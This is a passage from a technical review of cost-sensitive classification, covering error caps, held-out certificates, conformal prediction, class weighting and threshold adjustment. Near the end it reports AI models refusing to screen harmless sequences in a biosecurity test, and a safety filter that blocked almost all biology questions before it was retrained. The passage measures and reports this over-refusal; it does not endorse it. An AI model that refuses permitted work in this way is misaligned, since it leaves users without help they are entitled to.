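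The capped methods showed a different weakness on satellite images of six kinds of ground. Ordinary classifiers already had an error rate on grey soil well below the 15% cap, and the capped methods let that rate rise in order to reduce errors elsewhere. That is harmless for soil, but a designer who caps missed pedestrians at 1% probably doesn't want a classifier that misses 0.5% to miss more of them in exchange for fewer errors of other kinds. Keeping a substantial weight $w_{ij}$ on the capped error discourages this.

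### Meeting a cap on data already seen

Tian and Feng's guarantees are approximate. If their assumptions hold, the error rates approach the caps or fall below them as the amount of data grows, but for any finite dataset the rates may be somewhat above the caps.

Tong and colleagues measured how often this happens. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each from the two bell curves and, for each one, chose the cutoff that just kept the observed miss rate within 5%. The true miss rate was above 5% for about half of the cutoffs. Cross-validation did no better. When they chose the cutoff on a separate test set, about 30% of the classifiers still had a true miss rate above 5%.

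The best capped classifier has a miss rate exactly at the cap, so an estimate of that classifier is about as likely to exceed the cap as to stay below it. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no method that converges to the best capped classifier can guarantee a miss rate within the cap on finite data. A designer has to settle for one of two weaker guarantees. Control in expectation keeps the miss rate within the cap on average over repeated datasets, while control in probability allows a chance of at most $\delta$ that the miss rate exceeds the cap.

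### How many dangerous cases a certificate takes

Suppose a finished classifier is run on $n$ new dangerous cases and misses none. If its true miss rate were $\alpha$ or higher, the chance of this result would be at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. To claim a miss rate below $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, a tester needs that chance to be no more than $\delta$:

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

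For a cap of 5% on the miss rate at 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 cases without a miss (2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, rounded up). A single miss raises the number required, because the tester must also include the probability that a bad classifier would miss exactly one case.

| Cap on the miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
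| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

(Tong and colleagues give the same formula, but they print the 29 cases for a 10% cap against a 5% cap at 90% confidence, which actually needs 45.)

At 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the cap. Only dangerous cases count, so if 1% of a car's images show pedestrians, a tester has to label about 300,000 images to find 2,995 that do. The cases must also be independent, and 59 video frames of the same pedestrian are much closer to one case than to 59.

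A certificate means little if the developer keeps testing classifiers until one passes. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 5% passes the 59-case test about one time in 20. If a developer tests 20 such classifiers, each on its own set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

### Thresholds from held-out cases

Tong and colleagues' umbrella algorithm uses the same reasoning to choose a threshold rather than to test a finished classifier. It works with any model that outputs a score. Here a higher score means a case looks more harmless.

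1. Set aside $n$ dangerous cases, half of those available in the standard version.
2. Train the model on everything else.
3. Score the held-out dangerous cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Label a new case harmless only if its score is above the $k$th of these.

The remaining question is which $k$ to use. Let $c$ be the score that a fraction $\alpha$ of all dangerous cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if the number $m$ of held-out scores above $c$ is no more than $n-k$. Each score lies above $c$ with probability $\alpha$, so the chance of exceeding the cap is at most

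$$\sum_{m=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{m}\, \alpha^m (1-\alpha)^{n-m}$$

The algorithm takes the smallest $k$ for which this is no more than $\delta$. With 59 held-out cases and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the threshold must be the highest score. With 100 cases, one may lie above the threshold, compared with 5 under the naive method. With 1,000 cases, 38 may, compared with 50. The safety margin therefore causes fewer false alarms when there are more held-out cases.

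The guarantee requires the held-out cases to be independent draws from the same population as future dangerous cases, and it no longer holds if conditions change. It doesn't require calibrated probabilities or a good model, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that it doesn't require a minimum amount of training data. With a bad model, the limit on misses still holds, but there are more false alarms. If the scores are pure noise, a miss rate of 5% comes with a false-alarm rate of 95%.

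Labeling errors can also push the threshold up, because harmless cases mislabeled as "dangerous" in the held-out data have high scores. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that this makes the original algorithm overly cautious, and corrects for it by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

The method can also limit a single type of confusion. For example, a car maker could hold out 299 images of pedestrians and allow the label "background" only when an image's background probability is higher than that of every held-out image. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of pedestrians would then get that label, regardless of how often the classifier mistook pedestrians for vehicles. For classes ordered by severity, *HNPclassifier* (2026) describes software that sets thresholds one at a time, starting with the most severe class. The software limits only the errors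 that make a case look less serious than it is.

One of Tong and colleagues' examples shows that a small number of dangerous cases can't support a strict cap on the rate of missing them. In records from the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass killings by states, only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of a mass killing. Holding out half of these leaves 30, too few to guarantee a 5% cap even at 90% confidence. They suggest a 20% cap at that confidence, if analysts can accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. On these records, that would mean up to about 2,500 false alarms to catch at least 48 of the 60.

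### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for a classifier that may output several labels at once. It scores how badly each label fits a case, usually as one minus the label's probability. On a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases, it finds the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$th smallest score of the true labels. For a new case, it outputs the set of labels whose scores are at or below this value. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

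The standard version gives this guarantee for all cases together. If only 1.7% of cases are dangerous, a method can leave the dangerous label out of the set for every dangerous case and still be right 98.3% of the time. A class-conditional version, also called Mondrian, avoids this by calculating a separate cutoff for each class from that class's calibration cases. A dangerous case then gets the single label "harmless" with probability at most $\alpha$.

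This takes fewer cases than the umbrella algorithm, 19 instead of 59 for a cap of 5%, because it controls the miss rate only in expectation. With 19 calibration cases, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 5% can be as high as $0.95^{19}$, or 38%.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested these methods on 15 datasets with a rare positive class, using seven kinds of model and a target of 90%. Their system refers a case to a person unless the prediction set contains exactly one label. They assign a penalty of 10 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm.

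| Method | Rare cases with the true label in the set | Cases referred | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
| Standard conformal | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Class-conditional conformal | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Class-conditional, cost-controlled | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 |

Standard conformal prediction sets a coverage rate across all cases, so it can miss most of a rare class, while the class-conditional version sets the rate within each class. With boosted trees on truck air-pressure failures, which made up 1.7% of the cases, the standard method covered 0.8% of failures and the class-conditional version covered 89.8%.

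The savings are much less certain. The costs in the table must leave out nearly all of the reviewers' time, because referring 71.9% of cases at even 0.1 each would cost 0.072. On these figures, class-conditional prediction beats the cost-based threshold only if a referral costs less than (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383, about half as much as a false alarm. Singh and colleagues also report a 38.6% saving at a referral cost of 0.5, but for that figure they put the cost of the threshold method at 0.510 instead of 0.340. Their main comparison assumes reviewers never make mistakes.

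Even when coverage is high, the system can also make many errors among the cases it decides alone. Suppose that of 1,000 dangerous cases, 100 get only the label "harmless", 700 get both labels and 200 get only "dangerous". Coverage is 90%, but the system has missed a third of the 300 cases it decided alone. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) makes this objection and sets thresholds that cap both kinds of error among the decided cases.

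### Caps against prices

A cap suits a harm that people refuse to weigh against other errors, such as the insulting label in Google's photo app. It's also easier to write into a contract or a regulation, because a tester can check a miss rate without agreeing on how much a false alarm matters. A cost ratio doesn't guarantee a particular miss rate, because the rate also depends on the model and on how common danger is. Nobody knows it until the classifier has been tested.

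But a cap ignores how much it costs to meet. The bell-curve example makes the cost easy to calculate:

| Cap on the miss rate | False-alarm rate | Implied price of a miss, classes equally common | Implied price, 1 case in 100 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 3.6 false alarms | 360 |
| 1% | 63% | 14 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 86% | 65 | 6,500 |
| 0.01% | 96% | 230 | 23,000 |

A cap on missed dangerous cases doesn't limit the number of false alarms. Some dangerous cases look more harmless than almost any harmless one, so a strict enough cap forces the classifier to flag everything that resembles them. A rule that minimizes expected cost would stop flagging more cases once preventing another miss would add more false alarms than it was worth.

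A cap on a rate also doesn't limit the amount of harm. A fleet of cars that passes ten times as many pedestrians will miss ten times as many at the same rate. The rate is also an average over the class. If a tenth of pedestrians are out at night and a car misses 40% of them, they add 4 percentage points to the overall miss rate, so the car can still meet a 5% cap. A separate cap for night-time pedestrians would prevent this, but it would require another 59 held-out cases.

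Every binding cap has a multiplier, which a designer can check before adopting the cap. If a cap on missed pedestrians implies 6,500 false alarms for each miss avoided, and each false alarm is an emergency stop on a motorway, the cap could easily injure more people than it protects. If it implies only 3.6 false alarms for each miss avoided, the cap is probably far too loose.

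## Whether to put the costs in training or apply them afterwards

A designer who has a cost ratio, whether from direct judgement or from a cap on misses, can put it in the training loss or in the decision rule. Elkan recommended the decision rule, but only for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. Researchers still disagree about neural networks, partly because many experiments compare a model trained with costs against one that ignores costs altogether.

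### Why both routes should give the same decisions

Consider a group of inputs that look alike to the classifier, and let $q_y$ be the true probability of class $y$ in that group. If the model outputs $p$ and the class weights are $w$, the expected class-weighted cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_y w_y q_y \log p_y$$

Dividing this by the constant $\sum_k w_k q_k$ doesn't change which output is best. It gives an ordinary cross-entropy with a new target in place of $q$, and ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target. The best output is therefore

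$$p_y = \frac{w_y q_y}{\sum_k w_k q_k}$$

Suppose 5% of a group of chest X-rays show pneumonia, and training gives pneumonia cases a weight of 99 and all others a weight of 1. The weighted model should output 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95), or 0.84, for this group, while a model trained without weights should output 0.05. If $q$ is the fraction of a group with pneumonia and the weighted model picks the more probable class, it flags the group when $99q > 1-q$, which means $q$ is above 1%. When a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the minimum-expected-cost rule applies the same 1% threshold to the unweighted model, so both models would flag the same X-rays.

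*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a whole matrix of gains. Its loss for an example of class $i$ is $-\sum_k G_{ik}\log p_k$, where $G_{ik}$ is the gain from predicting $k$ when the truth is $i$. By the same argument, the best output for class $k$ is proportional to its expected gain, $\sum_i q_i G_{ik}$. Rangwani and colleagues' loss has the same best outputs and so leads to the same decisions.

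This equivalence is exact only in the ideal case, so any difference between the two approaches in practice must come from a limited model, limited data or imperfect optimisation.

### Recovering the probabilities

Even in the ideal case, the two models give a user different scores. The weighted model is badly calibrated by design, so a doctor who reads its 0.84 as a probability will think that pneumonia is likely, although 19 out of 20 patients with that score don't have it.

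For class weights, *VX-One*'s logit correction amounts to dividing each output probability by its class's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the example, 0.84/99 is about 0.0085 and 0.16/1 is 0.16, so the pneumonia probability is again 0.05.

Autor and colleagues show that, for a full gain matrix, multiplying the outputs by the inverse of the matrix, suitably arranged, and rescaling recovers the probabilities. If the matrix has no inverse, different probabilities can produce the same outputs, so no formula can recover the probabilities from them.

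This correction can also magnify small errors. In the road example with true probabilities of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90, the expected gains from predicting pedestrian and vehicle are nearly equal. If the model overestimates the pedestrian output by 3%, the recovered vehicle probability falls from 0.07 to about 0.036. A designer who needs both good decisions and good probabilities can more simply train without costs and keep the probabilities as they are.

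### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues argue that weighting can also make the decisions worse. They divide a classifier's task into learning (finding features that separate the classes) and choosing (turning what the model has learned into an output). Class weights lead to the right choices. But training reduces the loss, so the weights also affect how much the model gains by learning one distinction instead of another.

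To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model can't tell apart the X-rays in some group, and then learns a feature that splits the group into two equal halves with different rates of pneumonia. The table shows how much the average loss falls, assuming the best possible outputs before and after. The unequal weights have a ratio of 99 to 1 and an average of 1.

| What the model learns | Fall in loss, equal weights | Fall in loss, weights of 1.98 and 0.02 |
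|---|---|---|
| To split a 50% group into halves at 20% and 80% | 0.193 | 0.008 |
| To split a 1% group into halves at 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

With the unequal weights, the ideal outputs for the 20% and 80% halves are 0.96 and 0.997. Both are close to 1, so telling the halves apart hardly affects the loss. Multiplying both weights by a constant doesn't solve this, because the designer would have to lower the learning rate to keep training stable.

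The table also gives an argument for weighting. At a cost ratio of 99, the decision threshold is 1%, so a classifier should flag both the 20% half and the 80% half, and learning to separate them changes no decision. Weighting slightly increases the benefit of separating the 0.2% half from the 1.8% half, which does affect decisions because the threshold lies between them. The lost benefit in the first row therefore does harm only if learning to recognise obvious cases also helps the model recognise faint ones. That is plausible for images, since clear and faint cases of the same disease share many features, but Autor and colleagues did not test it directly.

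### Experiments on X-rays and photographs

They tested whether weighting gives worse results. For X-rays, they started with a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest images and kept the 91,324 that had a single label, counting "no finding" as a label. They trained a 121-layer convolutional network on 70% of these for 40 passes and tested it on 20%. For photographs, they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

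In most tests, one class had 99 times the weight of every other class, but one X-ray test weighted each class by its rarity. For each set of weights, Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with unweighted training followed by the adjustment $w_yq_y/\sum_k w_kq_k$. They scaled the weights so that a model that outputs only the base rates starts with the same loss under either method. They repeated each training run five times.

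The table gives the averages. Weighted loss measures the outputs, and lower is better. Utility measures the decisions by adding up the weights of the correctly classified images, and higher is better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
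| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the costs after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every test, even though weighted training trains the model to minimise that loss. For every class except infiltration, the worst run with costs applied afterwards also had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The difference in the utility of the decisions was smaller. Applying the costs afterwards gave about 6% higher utility for pneumonia, but the two methods tied on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and infiltration. On cats, it reduced loss by 27% but improved utility by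 only 0.1%.

The pneumonia result depends on few patients. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images, so a test set of around 18,000 probably contained about 55 cases, each counting 99 times as much as any other image. Autor and colleagues also report each run at whichever point in training gave the best test result. This makes both methods look better than they are, though for pneumonia the adjusted model had the lower loss after every training pass.

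Weighted training had a lower weighted loss than unweighted training without the adjustment, so the worst of the three options is to train without costs and then pick the most probable class.

Statistical noise could explain the results just as well as weaker learning. About 190 of the 64,000 training images show pneumonia, so about one in 21 batches of 16 contains a case, and that image has more than six times the weight of the other 15 together. By a standard formula for weighted averages, the weighted training set is only about as informative as 3,500 equally weighted images. Autor and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because, if it were right, unadjusted, unweighted training would beat weighted training. But unadjusted outputs reflect the wrong cost ratio, so they would do badly however precisely the model estimated them.

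Either explanation favours adjusting afterwards for problems like these, but neither shows that it is always better. In earlier work on pneumonia as a two-class problem, three of the same researchers found an effect in the same direction that was too small to matter much in practice. The experiments also used only class weights, so they don't show what happens when each pair of classes has its own cost.

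### Why class weights fade

Class weights matter most when a model has to get some training examples wrong. A straight line can't separate two overlapping classes, so the weights influence which examples end up on the wrong side. An overparameterised model can fit every training example, so this trade-off doesn't arise.

The reason is clearest for a linear classifier that already gets every training example right. Let $R$ be the length of its parameter vector and $m$ an example's margin, which is its distance from the decision boundary. The example's score is $Rm$. When scores are large, its weighted cross-entropy is close to

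$$w\,e^{-Rm} = e^{-R\left(m - \frac{\log w}{R}\right)}$$

A weight of $w$ has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $(\log w)/R$. For a weight of 99, the shift is 0.46 when $R$ is 10 and 0.0046 when $R$ is 1,000. Training keeps increasing $R$, because larger scores lower the loss on every correctly classified example. The boundary eventually approaches the one with the largest margin, which depends only on the positions of the nearest examples.

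In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to separate cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class-weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. Models trained with different class weights agreed on individual images about as often as models trained with the same class weights but different random starting values.

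The weights may have had little effect only because the data were easy. If a photograph clearly shows a cat, changing the costs shouldn't change the best label. Byrd and Lipton repeated the test after flipping 5% of the training labels. A classifier that had learned the resulting 5% and 95% probabilities would change its decisions at any weight ratio above 19. The network fitted the flipped labels instead, and the weights still had little effect.

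The fading is so slow that many real systems finish training before it is complete. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle under the more extreme weights, while the usual training lasts three or four. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps $R$ from growing, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common regulariser, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training set also had a lasting effect.

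In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that for linear models on separable data, weights affect how fast the classifier approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary is. Their bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only halves it. When the model can't separate the examples, the weights still determine where the boundary ends up. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, found this difference on two interlocking crescents of points. After 10,000 passes through the data, the weights still affected a logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, but not a small neural network.

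Fading probably doesn't explain the pneumonia result, because both methods reached their lowest loss within the first ten passes. But it does make the effect of a weight of 99 depend on when training stops and how strong the regularisation is, so a designer can't assume that the finished model treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Losses that change the margin

If weights fade because they only multiply the loss, a designer can instead change the score inside the exponential. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three kinds of adjustment in one loss. For two classes it is

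$$\ell = \omega_y \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_y}\, e^{-\Delta_y s}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the model's score in favour of the true class, $\omega_y$ is an ordinary class weight, $\iota_y$ is an additive shift and $\Delta_y$ multiplies the score. Late in training, the loss on an example is close to $\omega_y e^{\iota_y} e^{-\Delta_y R m}$. The weight and the shift contribute only constant factors, so their effect fades as $R$ grows, while the effect of $\Delta_y$ persists because it multiplies $R$.

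Kini and colleagues prove that a linear model trained this way on separable data ends with margins inversely proportional to the multipliers. If $\Delta$ is 0.5 for the dangerous class and 1 for the harmless one, the boundary will be twice as far from the nearest dangerous example as from the nearest harmless one. Early in training the multipliers have the opposite effect, because when all scores are zero, each example's gradient is proportional to its $\Delta$, so the dangerous class initially has half the influence. The additive shift can compensate for this and speed up training. Rangwani and colleagues' logit adjustment is also an additive shift, so its effect should also fade if training continues long after the model fits every example.

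Researchers developed these losses mainly for rare classes. A cost ratio doesn't determine the right multipliers, because doubling a margin doesn't necessarily halve the number of misses. The designer has to tune the multipliers on held-out data, as they would a threshold.

*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) compared this approach with adjustment after training. The paper derived approximate error rates for linear classifiers with many more dimensions than examples, and judged methods by their error rate on the worst class. Ordinary training did badly on rare classes because noise from the common classes' examples dominated what the model learned about the rare ones. Subtracting a tuned constant from each class's logit after training largely corrected this.

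A margin-changing loss that divides score differences by a constant specific to the true class also worked. Adjustment afterwards did better when all classes were equally easy to recognise or when the common classes were easier, but the margin-changing loss could do better in other cases. A third method, which scales each class's logits separately, failed badly on some problems whatever its settings. When Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image model, this third method did about as well as the margin-changing loss but was more sensitive to tuning.

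Adjusting for costs after training remains competitive even where class weights lose their effect. The designer still needs held-out data to set the adjustment, because a model that fits every training example gives nearly all of them probabilities close to 0 or 1.

### When no threshold can produce the best classifier

The case for training with costs is best established for models that are too simple for the problem. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove that if the model family contains the true probabilities, ordinary training followed by a change of threshold is optimal in the limit of infinite data. If the family doesn't contain them, its best classifier can depend on the cost ratio in ways that changing the threshold can't reproduce.

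Their example has two classes with bell-curve distributions in two dimensions. One is spread out horizontally and the other vertically, so the ideal boundary is a curve, which a linear classifier has to approximate with a straight line. The best line follows one part of the curve when misses are weighted very heavily and another part when false alarms are. At the extremes, the two lines are at right angles. Ordinary training gives a single diagonal line, which a new threshold can shift but not rotate, as in Mao and colleagues' example.

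Dmochowski and colleagues recommend weighted cross-entropy for such models. For any probability $s$ that the model gives to the wrong class, $s \le -\log(1-s)$, so the weighted loss is at least the expected cost of a prediction drawn from the model's probabilities. Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on that cost. For a linear model, the weighted loss also has no false minima where training could get stuck.

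Training with costs often gave only small gains in their experiments. With ten training examples in the bell-curve problem, no method could reliably find the best line. With thousands of examples, adjusting the threshold already brought the cost close to the minimum, because most of the remaining avoidable errors had low costs. On two medical datasets with 306 and 748 cases, training with costs made no substantial difference. On two larger datasets with 19,020 and 32,561 cases, training directly on a smooth version of the expected cost gave a visible improvement over changing the threshold.

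The largest difference came from 1,000 loan applications to a German bank, where the cost of each error depended on the applicant's loan. Ordinary training with an adjusted threshold earned 3.0 marks per applicant, compared with 19.8 for weighted training. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7 marks, so the averages alone don't show a clear difference. Dmochowski and colleagues report a significant result from a sign test, which counts how often one method beats the other. The test ignores the size of each win, so it supports a difference between the methods but not the size of the gain.

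*Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising* (Hummel and McAfee, 2017) reached a similar conclusion about predicting how often people click on adverts. A loss based on the economic harm of a wrong prediction can improve results when the model is misspecified, but the gain is likely to be small.

Uncertainty about the costs is another reason to apply them after training. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives training losses, including cross-entropy, by averaging the cost of errors over a range of possible costs. A loss built for one exact cost ratio depends on which side of a single threshold each case falls, whereas cross-entropy encourages accurate probabilities at every threshold, which is useful if the costs might change.

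The argument from misspecification applies less to a modern neural network, which is much more flexible than a straight line. But a network small enough to run in a car may still be unable to represent the true probabilities, and a larger one may not have enough dangerous examples to learn them.

### New examples near a costly boundary

If a network already fits all its training examples, a designer can create examples that it doesn't fit. Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, do this for chosen pairs of classes. Suppose mistaking class $y$ for class $z$ is costly. Their method takes a training image of class $y$ and repeats these steps:

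1. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the probability of $z$.
2. Keep the total change within a fixed limit.
3. Stop if the network now predicts $z$, or undo the last change and stop if it predicts some third class.

Each altered image keeps its true label, $y$, and goes back into training with a weight based on the cost of the confusion. These images lie close to the boundary between $y$ and $z$, so fitting them pushes that boundary towards $z$ and away from the real examples of $y$, and hardly moves the other boundaries.

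Chen and colleagues first took networks that had already fitted handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and trained them further with a loss that penalised only one chosen confusion. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of classes, and the penalty alone did not make the chosen confusions any rarer. Ho and Wookey had found that a penalty more than halved the chosen confusions on handwritten digits, but they included it in the loss from the start of training. The timing may explain the difference, since a network that already fits every example leaves few errors to penalise.

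The main application is checking that a pharmacy has put the right pills in a bottle. The dataset has 13,955 images of 20 products. A pharmacist set costs of 8 to 10 for four dangerous confusions, and all other errors cost 1.

| Method | Total cost on test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.0 | 99.61% |
| Logarithmic penalty on confusions | 31.0 | 99.53% |
| Network that predicts costs directly | 29.2 | 99.53% |
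| Altered training images | 18.0 | 99.68% |

The network with ordinary training made three dangerous errors and eight minor ones. The new method halved the total cost, but the whole reduction came from two images, where it corrected dangerous errors with costs of 10 and 8. The comparison also puts the ordinary network at a disadvantage, because the pharmacist chose the dangerous pairs by reviewing that network's mistakes.

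CIFAR-10 provides better evidence. With randomly generated costs, the altered images lowered the average cost from 5.49 to 4.20 per hundred images, while accuracy fell from 95.70% to 95.54%. The logarithmic penalty lowered the cost only to 5.07. In another test on the pill images, a smaller network that couldn't fit its training set as closely benefited more consistently from the penalty, which fits the explanation that penalties have less effect in large networks.

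None of these comparisons includes the minimum-expected-cost rule. Chen and colleagues mention the approach but object that large networks are overconfident. Recalibration often reduces overconfidence with little effort, and they could have recalibrated the ordinary network before using the pharmacist's costs. Their results show that altered images can succeed where penalties fail, but not that altered images work better than applying the costs afterwards.

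### Tuning for the costs

A designer can also apply costs between training and the decision rule, when choosing a model's settings. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, study problems where a classifier may flag only a limited number of cases. A hospital, for example, might have time for only 50 follow-up scans a day. The aim is to find as many dangerous cases as possible within that limit.

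With a limit on capacity, as with a cap on misses, the best rule is the minimum-expected-cost rule for some cost ratio. It flags the cases most likely to be dangerous until the capacity runs out. Fraiman and Fraiman also prove that, if a model's score has no settings left to tune, their method is the same as choosing a threshold after training. It can do better only when the limit also affects the score.

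They tested this on credit-card clients in Taiwan, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which estimates a client's risk of default from the most similar past clients. One version chose the number of neighbours that gave the best accuracy, then applied a threshold to stay within the limit. The other chose the number of neighbours and the threshold together, to find the most defaults within the limit. The second version did better at every default rate they tried, and its advantage was largest when defaults were rarest.

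This is an advantage, but accuracy is a poor way to choose a setting when defaults are rare. A designer could instead choose the setting that gives the most accurate probabilities, or the fewest missed defaults once the threshold is applied. Neither choice changes the training loss.

Fraiman and Fraiman also modified a support vector machine, which scores each case by comparing it with selected training examples. Their version keeps only about 30 of roughly 100 examples, choosing them one at a time to find the most defaults within the limit. It found more defaults than a standard machine with an adjusted threshold. But they fixed the standard machine's settings in advance, so the comparison again favours the method that got more tuning.

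Their most striking figure comes from a weaker comparison. With 10,000 clients, 200 future defaults and time to review 600 clients, a random forest with an adjusted threshold would find about 60 defaults. The same kind of model with its usual threshold would find fewer than one. This is strong evidence for adjusting the decision rule, but the comparison doesn't test training with costs.

### What a fair test requires

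In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), training with costs raised recall on the most severe failures from 0.851 to 0.998. An increase like this can come from a better model or just from more alarms. When the study compared its adaptive weights with fixed ones at equal false-alarm rates, recall was 0.986 with adaptive weights and 0.984 with fixed ones, so the simpler method gave nearly all the benefit at that operating point.

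Kang and Mussmann (2026) examined costs that differ from one example to the next. Evaluating models with these costs changed the results, but training with them did not reliably produce better models. A designer may therefore need individual costs to choose between models, even if the training loss does not include them.

A fair test of whether costs belong in training would give both routes the same advantages:

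1. Train one model with costs and one without, using the same data and the same effort to tune each.
2. Recalibrate the ordinary model on validation data and apply the costs in its decision rule. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* and several other studies omitted this step.
3. Adjust the threshold of the model trained with costs as well, since its built-in operating point may not be the one its designer intended.
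4. Compare miss rates at the same false-alarm rate, or total costs if there are more than two classes, on test data that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Repeat the training several times, because random starting values alone can change the number of rare errors.

Such a test needs many dangerous cases if the difference is small. Distinguishing a recall of 0.986 from one of 0.984 with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 severe failures for each model. Testing both models on the same cases would reduce this number, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison.

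## What fewer dangerous errors cost

A classifier that only flags more cases moves along its ROC curve, so it misses fewer dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. A classifier that gets better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones has a higher curve, and both kinds of error can fall at once. A lower miss rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Moving along the curve or raising it

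In the earlier bell-curve example, scores are centred on 0 for dangerous cases and on 2 for harmless ones. Capping the miss rate at 5% gives a false-alarm rate of 36%, and tightening the cap to 1% raises it to 63%. If a better model puts the two centres 3 apart, the false-alarm rate is 9% with a 5% cap and 25% with a 1% cap. The better model therefore produces fewer false alarms under the stricter cap than the old model does under the looser one, though building it may take more labelled data or computing.

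*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often language models refused to engage when asked to screen 200 sequences, 100 of them stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. If a refusal counts as an alarm, Opus did better on both. Changing Sonnet's threshold for refusing could not produce Opus's result, because it could not raise one count while lowering the other. However, a refusal was also a failure to screen the sequence, and any detection rate for the sequences Opus did screen is based on the remaining 29 toxin stand-ins.

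When a developer publishes only one error rate, outsiders cannot tell whether its classifier improved or its decision boundary moved. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules that separate harmful from harmless content and retrained the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the filter is now better at subtle distinctions and that the boundary has also moved to let more requests through. It checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate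 for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% reduction came from each change.

Experiments on cost-sensitive training can also leave out false alarms. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* reports a 13-point loss of accuracy with its largest reduction in misses, but gives no count of false alarms for that result.

### Ten dangerous requests in a million

False alarms are most common when danger is rare. Suppose an AI system receives 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones, or 9.5 on average. Any of the other 999,990 requests, all harmless, could cause a false alarm.

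| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Alarms for each dangerous request caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,054 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 12 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than 99.9% of alarms here are false, and most are still false at 0.01%.

The area under the ROC curve is a poor guide to performance at such low rates. A filter that gives 98% of dangerous requests a higher score than any harmless one, and scores the other 2% at random, has an area of 0.99. A filter whose scores for harmless and dangerous requests follow two bell curves of equal width can have the same area. The table shows how many dangerous requests each filter would catch.

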